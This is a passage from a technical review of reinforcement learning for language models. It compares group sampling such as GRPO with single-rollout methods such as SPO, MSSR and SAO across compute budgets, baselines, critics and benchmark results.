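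A larger group also makes a larger batch, which can require a different learning rate. Cheng and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of attempts per update, so a run with $n = 512$ had eight times the learning rate of a run with $n = 8$ and the same $B$. On the easy set, they also added terms to the objective that kept the model's answers varied and close to those of the original model. They left these terms out on the hard set, where the terms made training unstable. The two sets therefore differ in training recipe as well as difficulty, although the trends on the easy set were the same without the extra terms.

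### How the best group size grows with the budget

To find the best group size for each budget, Cheng and colleagues fixed $B$ at 32 and trained with a range of values of $n$. They regularly tested each model on 300 unseen problems of the same kind, averaging over four attempts per problem, and plotted the score against the number of training attempts used so far. For each run, they kept only the points where the score reached a new high and fitted a smooth rising curve through them. The best group size for a given budget is the $n$ whose curve is highest at that budget. The compute-optimal frontier is the line that follows the highest curve across budgets.

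With 32 tasks per update, one million attempts are enough for about 3,900 updates if $n = 8$, but only 61 if $n = 512$. The model goes through the easy set about 21 times with $n = 8$, whereas with $n = 512$ it sees less than a third of the problems, each of them once. As one would expect, small groups did better at low budgets. Their scores rose quickly and levelled off early, while runs with larger groups improved more slowly but for longer, so the best $n$ rose with the budget.

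On the easy set, the best group size levelled off at 512, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better. On the hard set, groups of 512 finished with lower scores than smaller groups, and Cheng and colleagues put the best size at 128. They attribute this limit to the fixed model and fixed set of tasks, because extra attempts at the same problems cannot replace new problems. In a test with only 500 easy problems, the score peaked at $n = 256$ and was lower at 512.

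The ceiling also varies between models. On problems that were easy for each model, the best group size was 64 for Qwen3 and 16 for Llama. So the rise in the best group size with budget seems fairly general, but 512 won't necessarily suit another training run.

These scores come from unseen problems. On the training problems, Cheng and colleagues found that smaller groups often earned more reward for the same number of attempts. They attribute this to smaller groups returning to each problem more often and improving quickly on the easier problems, which raises the average. Much of the advantage of larger groups was therefore that their learning carried over better to new problems, which is different from finding solutions that small groups miss. Even with a higher average reward, though, a small group may never learn to solve a few of the training tasks.

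### Reliability on easy tasks, coverage on hard ones

Cheng and colleagues also measured two scores that separate sharpening from coverage. Best@4 is the same as pass@4, and worst@4 is the share of problems the model solves in all four attempts. For a problem with success probability $p$ and independent attempts, worst@4 is $p^4$.

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts best@4 only from 0.94 to nearly 1, but lifts worst@4 from 0.06 to 0.66. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 lifts best@4 from 0 to 0.34 and leaves worst@4 at almost zero.

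At the largest budget, the best group size depended on the metric. On the easy set, worst@4 was highest with larger groups than best@4 was. The model could already solve these problems sometimes, so the extra attempts mainly made it more reliable. On the hard set, best@4 was the metric that needed larger groups, because more attempts produced rare successes that helped the model solve new problems.

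Average reward, however, peaked at a smaller $n$ on the hard set than on the easy set. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many attempts on problems where every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Smaller groups allow more updates, which can improve the model on problems it already solves occasionally.

The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. If training draws tasks evenly, hopeless problems take up the same share of the budget whatever the group size. For a problem with a success probability of 0.001, a group of 128 fails completely 88% of the time and a group of 512 fails completely 60% of the time, so the smaller groups waste a larger share of their attempts. With smaller groups, though, an update after one success can raise the success probability before the next group of attempts at the problem, whereas a group of 512 makes all its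 attempts with the same policy.

The two scores conflicted most clearly on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. Larger groups raised best@4, but worst@4 was highest at $n = 64$. With $n = 256$, the model solved more problems at least once but fewer consistently, and its average reward fell.

### Dividing a batch of fixed size

Hardware often determines how many attempts fit into one update, so trying more tasks means trying each one fewer times. A batch of 8,192 attempts, for example, could hold eight attempts at each of 1,024 tasks or 256 attempts at each of 32 tasks.

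On the easy set, Cheng and colleagues found that more tasks per update worked better in runs with few updates, while more attempts per task worked better in runs with many. They attribute this to overfitting. One pass through 6,000 problems takes about six updates at 1,024 tasks per update and 188 updates at 32, so a long run with more tasks per update repeats the same problems far more often.

On the hard set, by contrast, the best choice moved from larger groups to more tasks and then back to larger groups as the number of updates grew. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model first needs large groups to get any successes, then needs more tasks to avoid overfitting to the few it has begun to solve.

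Cheng and colleagues also varied $B$ with $n$ fixed at 16, and $n$ with $B$ fixed at 32. In each case, they recorded how much the score on unseen problems changed.

| | Variation in score from changing $n$ | Variation in score from changing $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Hard set | 3.1% | 2.2% |

Attempts per task clearly mattered more on easy problems, but on hard problems the difference between 3.1% and 2.2% is too small to show which mattered more. With 300 test problems, chance alone can shift a single score by two or three percentage points, although comparisons between models are more precise because all the models are tested on the same problems.

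When Cheng and colleagues let all three factors vary, the best $n$ again rose with the budget, and $B$ made little difference within a moderate range. They recommend choosing $n$ for the budget, using the smallest $B$ that keeps training stable, and spending the remaining attempts on more updates. But they say it may be better to include more tasks in each batch when a run cannot return to the same tasks, which is the case for a model that learns from live use.

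Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller scale, with batch size times group size fixed at 1,024. The best group size was 32 at all but one of the points they checked during training. On the MATH problems it was mostly 64 and rose to 128 with larger budgets. Their theory of gradient noise predicts that the best size does not depend on the budget, so the rise fits the IsoCompute results better than it fits the theory.

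Most of these best group sizes are larger than the 18 to 24 that Gong and colleagues calculated for maths from the noise measurements described earlier, although Llama's 16 is smaller. Their calculation considered a single update with a fixed batch size. In the main IsoCompute comparison, $B$ stayed at 32, so increasing $n$ was the only way to get a larger and less noisy batch. Part of the apparent benefit of repeated attempts may therefore come from larger batches.

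### Why a simple bandit favours single attempts

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues work out what theory predicts for a single task. They treat the task as a bandit in which each possible response has its own parameter, and build on the convergence proof by Mei and colleagues for one sample per update. Averaging over $n$ samples divides the variance of the update by $n$. After $t$ updates, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward is then at most about

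$$\frac{K_1}{n\,t} + \frac{K_2}{t}$$

The constant $K_1$ comes from gradient noise, while $K_2$ is much smaller and would remain even without noise. Doubling the attempts shrinks the first term as much as doubling the updates does, but only more updates shrink the second term.

On one task, the budget is $C = n\,t$, so the limit on the gap becomes

$$\frac{K_1 + n\,K_2}{C}$$

For a given budget, this limit is lowest at $n = 1$, but it is only slightly higher for small groups. If $K_1$ is 100 times $K_2$, the limit is 7% higher with eight attempts per update than with one, and 2.3 times as high with 128.

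The formula gives an upper limit, not a prediction of actual performance, and the earlier bandit results showed that its constants can be enormous when the best response starts out rare. Still, it suggests the opposite of what the experiments found, which was that larger groups did better at high budgets, so Cheng and colleagues had to explain the difference.

### Interference between tasks

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the interference described earlier, in which learning one task makes a language model worse at another. The bandit has only one task, so interference cannot occur in it. They argue that larger groups limit interference by spreading progress more evenly over the tasks in each update. If so, this benefit can outweigh the loss from making fewer updates.

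Cheng and colleagues compared the success rates of individual training problems after runs with $n = 8$ and $n = 128$. They matched the total number of attempts, so each easy problem received 128 attempts in both runs and each hard problem received 256.

| | $n = 8$ | $n = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | After 16 passes, many problems are close to 100% success and some are close to 0% | After one pass, success rates are spread more evenly |
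| Hard set | After 32 passes, the gains are concentrated on some of the problems and many remain unsolved | After two passes, fewer problems remain unsolved |

Every problem in the easy set started with a success rate of at least 30%, so training made some of them much harder for the model. Training on some tasks also affected performance on others. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on the extremely hard problems, the model became much worse at easy ones. Adding easy problems to the training set largely prevented this but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

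Interference is therefore real, but the comparison does not prove that larger groups reduce it. The run with $n = 8$ made 16 times as many updates. If both runs had the same number of tasks per update, its learning rate was a quarter as high, so its parameters could have moved up to four times as far in total. Success rates could be more extreme simply because training had gone further. Comparing the two runs at the same average success rate would help to separate these explanations.

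GRPO's normalization could also explain the better coverage. As shown earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives hard tasks extra weight, which grows with group size. A task with 1% success gets about 1.4 times the weight of a task with 50% success when each group has eight attempts, and about 4.1 times when it has 128. A large group would therefore push the model towards hard tasks even if group size had no effect on interference.

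This can't be the whole explanation, because larger groups also did better on the hard set with PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic. Cheng and colleagues tested PPO with 16 to 256 attempts per task. On the easy set, the larger group sizes gave similar results and the scores levelled off sooner.

They also tested whether large groups help by providing a better baseline. With 128 tasks per update, they compared groups of 64 attempts, groups of 256, and a mixed method that generated 256 attempts, used all of them for the baseline, and trained on a random 64. The mixed method did about as well as groups of 64, and the full groups of 256 did best.

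This is consistent with the earlier first-of-eight experiment, in which a better baseline accounted for close to half of the gain from raising the number of attempts from one to eight. Going from no baseline to one estimated from a group of eight is a big improvement. But in a group of 64, estimating the baseline from the other attempts adds less than 2% to the noise, so improving the baseline further would help very little.

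Cheng and colleagues conclude that groups of 256 help mainly by broadening exploration. The full groups included more successes to learn from, but they also averaged the gradient over four times as many attempts. The experiment rules out the baseline as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining benefit comes from exploration.

### The Qwen2.5 scaling study

Results with smaller groups depend on budget in a similar way. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. In a side experiment on the 7-billion-parameter models, they compared GRPO runs that used 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem.

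With the same number of training problems, groups of 32 attempts gave the lowest error rate on unseen problems. This result is relevant when good problems are scarce and computation is plentiful, but it doesn't hold the sampling budget fixed, because groups of 32 use eight times as many attempts per problem as groups of four. When Tan and colleagues plotted the same runs against total computation, small groups did best at low budgets and large groups did best at high budgets.

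Their study also tested whether a model learns as much from returning to old tasks as from getting new ones. They kept the total number of task presentations fixed but drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems, so the model saw each problem more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. Up to a point, then, returning to an old problem was about as useful as seeing a new one. This is encouraging for single-rollout training, which relies on later attempts at a problem to make up for what one attempt missed.

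### BroRL: from 16 attempts per task to 512

The *BroRL* experiment tested a much larger change on a model that had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for 3,000 steps with the ProRL recipe, which uses 16 attempts per task. They continued training it in one run with the same recipe and in another with 512 attempts per task. The training tasks covered maths, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles.

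| | Starting model | 16 attempts, 535 more steps | 512 attempts, 107 more steps | 512 attempts, 191 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per step | – | 512 | 128 | 128 |
| Attempts generated | – | 10.4 million | 11.2 million | 20.0 million |
| Training time (hours) | – | 133.8 | 98.1 | 173.8 |
| Maths score | 61.69 | 62.02 | 62.62 | 63.03 |
| Code score | 52.00 | 52.74 | 53.31 | 54.20 |
| Reasoning puzzles score | 61.29 | 61.45 | 62.71 | 63.09 |

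The 512-attempt run finished ahead of the 16-attempt run by 1.01 points in maths and 1.46 in code, but it generated almost twice as many attempts and took 40 hours longer. After 107 steps, it had used about as many attempts as the 16-attempt run used in total. At that point, its lead was 0.60 points in maths, 0.57 in code and 1.26 on the puzzles, so more than a third of the final difference in maths and code came from training for longer.

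Also, about half of the 1.01-point maths lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The two final models were level on the MATH problems.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods problem by problem after about 140 hours of training each. Over more than 10,000 test problems, the average success rate was 0.33 percentage points higher with 512 attempts. The difference was highly statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the choice of test problems. But the test compares only one training run with another, so it does not show how much the result would change if both runs were repeated.

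Some of the advantage in training time came from the hardware. Generating 512 attempts at the same task uses a processor more efficiently than generating 16, because the processor spends less time waiting for data from memory. The system produced 72.4 attempts per second in groups of 512, compared with 36.5 in groups of 16. It could also use a larger share of them, since 62% came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% in the smaller groups. The figures for the complete runs imply a smaller gain of about 48% more attempts per hour, presumably because generation takes up only part of each run.

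The experiment favours more attempts per task over more tasks. The 16-attempt run trained on about 274,000 groups over its 535 steps, while the 512-attempt run trained on fewer than 14,000 in its first 107 steps. The 512-attempt run did better, but it also trained on eight times as many attempts per step and used a higher learning rate to match. A run with 16 attempts at each of 4,096 tasks would have had the same batch size, and could have shown whether the model needed more attempts per task or just larger batches. Liu and colleagues tested only 16 and 512 attempts, so they can't say where between them the gains begin.

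The experiment also started from a model that had levelled off under the 16-attempt recipe, so it shows that more attempts per task can help when that recipe no longer improves the model much. A model at the start of training might gain more from the extra updates that smaller groups allow.

### Single attempts on an equal budget

None of these studies tested one attempt per task. The smallest group size was eight in IsoCompute, four in the Qwen2.5 study and 16 in BroRL. Their curves mostly describe GRPO, so they can't be used to predict results at $n = 1$.

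*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does include $n = 1$ in a gradient measurement. It compares one attempt at each of many tasks with eight attempts at each of an eighth as many, for the same total. Both versions take their baselines from eight separate attempts per task, generated beforehand. With equally good baselines, single attempts gave a less noisy gradient, as the noise formula in the earlier section on groups predicts. However, the separate attempts did not count towards the budget, so the result shows the benefit of more varied tasks but leaves out the sampling needed for a good baseline.

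*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared complete training runs of PPO with a critic, which made one attempt per task, and GRPO, which made up to 16 attempts per task. Both methods had the same number of updates and of attempts per update. The maths runs used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, in up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores, in per cent, for one of the PPO settings.

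| Task type | Attempts per update | PPO, one attempt per task | GRPO, groups of up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| Terminal | 512 | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Sampling one attempt per task did better when updates were small, but the advantage disappeared as updates grew. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so they are less certain than the maths results, which average three runs.

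GRPO is at a particular disadvantage in the smallest maths batches. With four attempts per update, Wei and colleagues used two groups of two. Groups this small give a poor baseline, and GRPO learns nothing from a group when both attempts get the same reward, which happens often. As in the control tasks described earlier, PPO may also gain from a critic that scores the steps within an attempt. When PPO relied most heavily on those scores, GRPO overtook it in maths by one to two points once batches reached 1,024 attempts per update.

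Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of how a batch is divided by keeping the batch size fixed, varying the group size and measuring how closely each gradient matched the direction of the true gradient. For PPO, either the group size made little difference or small groups did best. This suggests that a method with a good critic loses little accuracy in its updates when it spreads its attempts over more tasks. The gradient measurements don't show whether the model loses rare solutions, and neither do the training runs, for which Wei and colleagues report average scores but not coverage.

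## When does single-rollout training match or beat group sampling?

Single-rollout training has matched or beaten GRPO in several comparisons where both methods made the same number of attempts per update. It needed a good substitute for the group baseline, either a running estimate of each task's success rate or a well-trained critic. With a poor substitute, it learned slowly or collapsed. None of these comparisons separates the effect of making fewer attempts per task from the other differences between the methods.

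### A running estimate for each task

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xu and Ding introduced in September 2025, keeps a record of how often the model solves each task. For every task it stores two numbers, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and uses their ratio as the baseline:

$$\hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The two numbers define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and $\hat v$ is its mean. After an attempt with reward $r$ (1 or 0), SPO updates them:

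$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r)$$

The factor $\rho$ ranges from 0.875 to 0.96, so old results gradually lose weight and the estimate behaves like an average over the last 8 to 25 attempts at the task. The factor is lower when the policy has changed more since its last attempt.

Before training starts, the model attempts every task eight times to provide a first estimate. If two of the eight attempts succeed, SPO sets $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 6$, which gives a baseline of 0.25. The table shows what happens after the next attempt if $\rho$ is 0.875 and the advantages in the batch have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

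| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus baseline | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Advantage after normalising over the batch | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| New $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 2.75 and 5.25 | 1.75 and 6.25 |
| Baseline for the next visit | 0.34 | 0.22 |

SPO calculates the advantage before it updates its baseline estimate, so the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. It also divides the advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so unlike GRPO, it gives no extra weight to very hard or very easy tasks.

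SPO does have a preference among tasks, though. It draws each one with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$$

A task with an estimated success rate of 0.5 comes up 11 times as often as one with an estimate of 0 or 1. This reduces the number of attempts on tasks the model has mastered, but it can also delay discovery. A task that the model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight initial attempts, after which it seldom comes up again. One success in those eight attempts would raise the estimate to 0.125 and make the task over seven times as likely to come up again.

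### SPO against GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. In each update, the model made one attempt at each of 2,048 tasks under SPO, and eight at each of 256 under GRPO. The scores below are percentages averaged over five maths competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem. The majority vote (maj@32) counts a problem as solved if the most common answer is correct.

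| | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 48.1 | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| Majority vote of 32 attempts | 57.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |

SPO led by 3.4 points on majority votes but by only 0.3 points on single attempts. Its average pass@k was also higher at every $k$ that Xu and Ding tested, by about 2.4 points overall.

A likelier explanation for SPO's results than the one Xu and Ding suggest is that its correct answers were spread over more problems. They suggest that SPO learned more repeatable solutions, but that should also have improved its results on single attempts. For an example of how spread matters, suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second has a higher pass@k. It also wins the majority vote on both problems if its wrong answers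 differ from one another. If this explanation is right, training on single attempts did not reduce coverage and may have increased it.

SPO's 4.4-point lead in the AIME 2025 majority vote amounts to only one or two problems, because the competition has 30 problems a year. SPO also chose its tasks differently, and a better choice of tasks might have helped GRPO too, since about 60% of GRPO's attempts early in training and over 80% later were in groups that gave no learning signal.

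The equal budgets also exclude SPO's initial attempts. For 10,000 tasks, these would take as much sampling as 39 updates, although researchers can reuse the results for other runs with the same model. In smaller tests without the initial attempts, SPO became unstable early in training and finished with a lower score, though removing the baseline altogether hurt performance much more.

### How a running estimate can fail

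Single-rollout training had a more serious problem with images. In *Stable and Efficient Single-Rollout RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on about 10,000 maths questions with pictures, charts or diagrams. Their first single-rollout version used a running estimate much like SPO's. The model's accuracy fell during training and its entropy collapsed, meaning it came to choose nearly the same tokens every time.

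Their remedy, Multimodal Stabilized Single-Rollout (MSSR), adds a bonus to the advantage $A$ of each token:

$$\min\big(|A|/0.4,\; 2H\big)$$

Here $H$ is the model's entropy at that token. The bonus reduces the penalty for a failed answer at tokens where the model was uncertain, so the model keeps trying alternatives. It can also turn a penalty into a reward. For example, with $A = -0.5$ and $H = 0.5$, the bonus is 1 and the new advantage is +0.5.

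| Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| Single attempts without the bonus | 41.1 | 53.8 |
| GRPO, 256 × 8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| MSSR, 2,048 × 1 | 49.5 | 58.6 |

MSSR reached GRPO's final accuracy on validation questions in half as many updates. With the larger model, each MSSR update took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.1 for GRPO. Over half of MSSR's 2.3-point lead with that model comes from one benchmark, the school problems in MMK12. GRPO trained without MSSR's bonus, even though other researchers had first used such bonuses with groups. The lead may therefore come more from the bonus than from single attempts.

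Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the variability of images and the lack of normalisation within a group. Their starting estimates may also have contributed, because they made only one initial attempt at each task but gave it the weight of the eight that Xu and Ding made. A task that the model solved half the time therefore started with a baseline of either 0 or 1. Group methods can also be unstable on images. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that training with DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, became less stable with fewer attempts per question, and its final setup used 16.

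In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out a subtler problem with SPO. It centres its advantages over attempts but averages its loss over tokens, so long attempts count more. Suppose a successful attempt of 100 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and a failed attempt of 300 tokens has −0.5. The average over attempts is zero, but the average over tokens is −0.25. SPO++ subtracts the token average, which changes the advantages to 0.75 and −0.25, so they average to zero over the 400 tokens. It also dates each result by the version of the policy that produced it, so that a slow attempt doesn't count as recent just because it arrived late.

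On the household tasks in ALFWorld, SPO++ raised the average reward during training above SPO's, from 0.53 to 0.72 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.68 for one with 2 billion. The gain on maths with Python was smaller, from 0.22 to 0.24. SPO++ also changed how quickly old results lose weight and how strongly training can penalise failures, but changing only the normalisation in a short test still raised a combined measure of learning by about 11 points. Ruan and colleagues did not compare SPO++ with GRPO, but the size of these gains suggests that a weak single-rollout result may reflect a flaw in the training recipe.

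Other tasks in the batch can also help set the baseline. *BASIS* (2026) estimates each task's expected reward by sharing information between single attempts at different tasks. With one attempt at each of 512 tasks per update, it was competitive with methods that made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, while using half the training budget.

### Asynchronous training and policy lag

In asynchronous training, attempts that finish early have to wait for the slowest one in their group. This wait increases the policy lag, which is the number of updates the model goes through between producing an attempt and learning from it.

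Xu and Ding simulated the waiting time for agents whose attempts vary widely in length. Collecting the first 24 of 48 single attempts took 112 seconds, and collecting the first three of six groups of eight took 486 seconds, about 4.3 times as long. But taking the first attempts to finish has a drawback for exploration because, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, it can favour short attempts. If the system discards the slow ones, the model may sample a better but slower strategy and never learn from it.

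Bai and colleagues found a smaller difference in real training. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 updates on eight GPUs, usually with four for generation and four for updates.

| Hours for 500 updates | Maths in one turn | Maths with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 GPUs for generation | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO, 6 GPUs for generation | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| Single attempts with a critic, 4 GPUs for generation | 31.8 | 35.5 |

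Much of GRPO's disadvantage disappeared when it had more processors for generation. Single-attempt training was then only 10% to 13% faster, counting the time spent training the critic. It also had much lower policy lag.

Lag can make training unstable, so Hou and colleagues exclude tokens whose probability has changed too much. For each token, they compute the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{then}}(\text{token})}$$

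where "then" is the moment when the model generated it. In their maths runs, a token contributes to the update only if the ratio is between 0.7 and 6. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates in their asynchronous system, but GRPO with this rule trained stably.

The rule can also discard part of a discovery, because the model doesn't learn from a rare strategy's tokens if other updates make them more than 30% less likely while the attempt waits. A single attempt spends less time waiting than an early attempt in a group, so this is less likely to happen to it.

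### A critic that scores individual steps

Hou and colleagues' method, Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), replaces the group with a critic. The critic predicts the final reward from every point in an attempt. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ is any reward received for that token, the change in outlook is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage adds up the changes from that token onwards, with a weight $\lambda$ that reduces the influence of later ones. Leaving out discounting of future rewards,

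$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

A coding agent might start a task with a predicted reward of 0.3. It finds the bug, which raises the prediction to 0.6, then makes a bad edit, which lowers it to 0.1. Its last step doesn't repair the damage, and the task fails with a reward of 0. The three changes are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1. If each later change counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it, the advantages are −0.16 for finding the bug, −0.58 for the edit and −0.10 for the last step. The edit therefore gets most of the penalty, whereas GRPO would penalize all three steps equally.

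An agent's record also contains text the model didn't write, such as error messages and test results. SAO skips this text when it computes advantages. It links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, so the critic doesn't have to predict values in the middle of a tool's output.

All this depends on the critic predicting rewards accurately, so SAO trains it to do so before reinforcement learning begins, then updates it twice for every policy update. During reinforcement learning, SAO also freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because training them made the critic unstable.

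Hou and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The model could use Python on the maths problems, and in SWE-Bench Verified an agent has to fix real software issues. Both methods made 128 attempts per update, with SAO making one attempt at each of 128 tasks and GRPO making eight attempts at each of 16. Both also used the new rule for excluding tokens.

| Pass@1 (%) | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, same token rule | SAO |
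|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The two methods performed similarly for about the first 400 updates, then SAO pulled ahead. Its 3.8-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to only about one problem, but SAO led on all five benchmarks.

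Much of SAO's lead seems to come from how it trains its critic. A version listed as having only the new token rule scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, just 0.7 points above GRPO. With one critic update per policy update instead of two, SAO scored 95.0%. Without frozen attention layers, it scored 90.6%, below GRPO.

Hou and colleagues got a far worse result when they replaced the critic with the average of each task's last eight rewards. The model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly lower than before training. SPO succeeded with a running estimate, perhaps because it had a better starting estimate and made 16 times as many attempts per update. With 17,000 training problems, a task would come up about once every eight updates of 2,048 attempts, but only once every 133 updates of 128 attempts. By then, the average of its old rewards may be a poor estimate of the current policy's performance.

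Hou and colleagues also simulated learning from live use, where each request allows only one attempt. A judge rewarded one writing style at a time, and the rewarded style changed twice. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. But the instructions listed the available styles and told the model to choose one, so the experiment tested how quickly the model could switch between known styles, not whether it could discover a rare one.

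### GLM-5.2

Hou and colleagues report that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. NVIDIA (2026) gives its release date as 16 June 2026. The team that developed its predecessor, *GLM-5* (2026), had already built a system for asynchronous reinforcement learning.

According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO. GLM-5.2 worked on tasks so long that the team had to divide attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average as a group. A critic can judge each attempt separately. SemiAnalysis lists SAO with compaction among the notable techniques of GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. Compaction shortens the record of a long run so that the model can continue. Z.ai's choice shows that single attempts are practical for a very large model, but because the reason was at least partly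 logistical, it is weak evidence about whether they explore as well as groups.

### Results without a pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic, so Bai and colleagues tested a version whose critic started as a copy of the policy. They trained this critic for ten updates before they began training the policy. For each update, GRPO again sampled eight attempts at each of 16 problems, and the single-rollout method sampled one attempt at each of 128. The evaluation used 90 problems from three years of AIME, with 16 attempts at each.

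On maths problems answered in one turn, GRPO led the single-rollout method in pass@1 by 9.9 points after 100 updates, 11.1 after 200 and 1.7 after 500. On problems that required Python, the single-rollout method was 6.0 points behind after 100 updates but 1.4 ahead at the end of training.

Bai and colleagues blame the slow start on the untrained critic. They measured the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explained. When the policy began to learn, this share was about −3 for one-turn maths and −5 for Python problems. A negative value means that the critic did worse than always predicting the average. The share reached zero at about update 30 for one-turn maths and update 36 for Python problems.

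The timing fits the Python results better than the one-turn results. On one-turn maths, the single-rollout method began to fall behind on its training problems after about 50 updates, when the critic was already better than a constant prediction. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little there because a one-turn solution has few separate decisions to evaluate. The two methods also handled policy lag differently, and only the single-rollout method used Hou and colleagues' rule for excluding tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling one attempt instead of eight.

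### Starting with groups, then switching

Li²SAO, the remedy Bai and colleagues propose, starts with groups of eight attempts per task. The policy learns from group-relative advantages while the critic learns to tell successes from failures on the same task. Subtracting the group's average reward from the critic's target prevents the critic from doing well merely by recognising easy tasks. The critic also learns only from the tokens after a success and a failure diverge, since their shared opening can't be used to predict which will succeed.

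Training switches permanently to single attempts once the critic explains over 20% of the variation within groups and ranks more than 65% of success–failure pairs correctly. Its smoothed scores must stay above both thresholds for ten updates in a row. The switch can happen after 60 updates at the earliest and 150 at the latest. It came at update 142 on one-turn problems and 137 on Python problems.

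| After 500 updates (%) | One-turn maths, pass@1 | One-turn maths, pass@16 | Maths with Python, pass@1 | Maths with Python, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.8 | 48.9 | 15.4 | 58.9 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 85.6 |
| Single attempts throughout | 61.9 | 84.4 | 63.2 | 87.8 |
| Groups first, then single attempts | 67.0 | 86.7 | 64.6 | 90.0 |

The combined method did best on every measure, but its lead over GRPO is hard to attribute to single attempts. On one-turn maths, it was already 7.4 points ahead after 100 updates, before it switched to single attempts. Up to then, both methods trained the policy on groups of eight with the same kind of advantage, and the critic did not affect the policy. The early lead must come from differences in how the methods handle policy lag, or from chance. After 500 updates, the lead had shrunk to 3.4 points.

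The comparison with using single attempts throughout training is more informative, because both methods used the same rule for excluding tokens. Starting with groups improved the final pass@1 by 5.1 points on one-turn maths and 1.4 points on Python problems. It also shortened training by two to three hours, because attempts were still short during the group phase.

### How much of the difference is due to exploration?

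In Bai and colleagues' runs, the choice between one attempt and eight per problem also determined how many problems the model saw. Over 500 updates of 16 problems each, GRPO could try at most 8,000 of the roughly 17,000 problems. Single attempts could reach every problem nearly four times. If each problem had its own better strategy, and each attempt had a constant 0.02 probability of finding it, single attempts would find it on about 1,240 problems and groups on about 1,190. Single attempts would lose this small advantage if updates between visits made the model less likely to try those strategies, but Bai and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

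Assigning credit to each token could explain SAO's entire lead over GRPO. Hou and colleagues tested two versions of SAO that gave every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 updates, these versions scored 2.5 and 4.0 points lower on AIME 2025 than the version that scored each token, and 4.0 and 6.3 points lower on BeyondAIME. SAO's final leads over GRPO on those benchmarks were 3.8 and 4.0 points. All three versions sampled one attempt per task, so group size can't explain the gaps between them.

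Bai and colleagues found that single-attempt training beat group sampling on Python tool-use problems but trailed it on one-turn maths. If missed strategies were the main drawback of single attempts, one might expect the opposite, because tool-use problems offer more ways to proceed. But a critic also helps more when an attempt has many steps, so its benefit could be offsetting a loss from reduced exploration.

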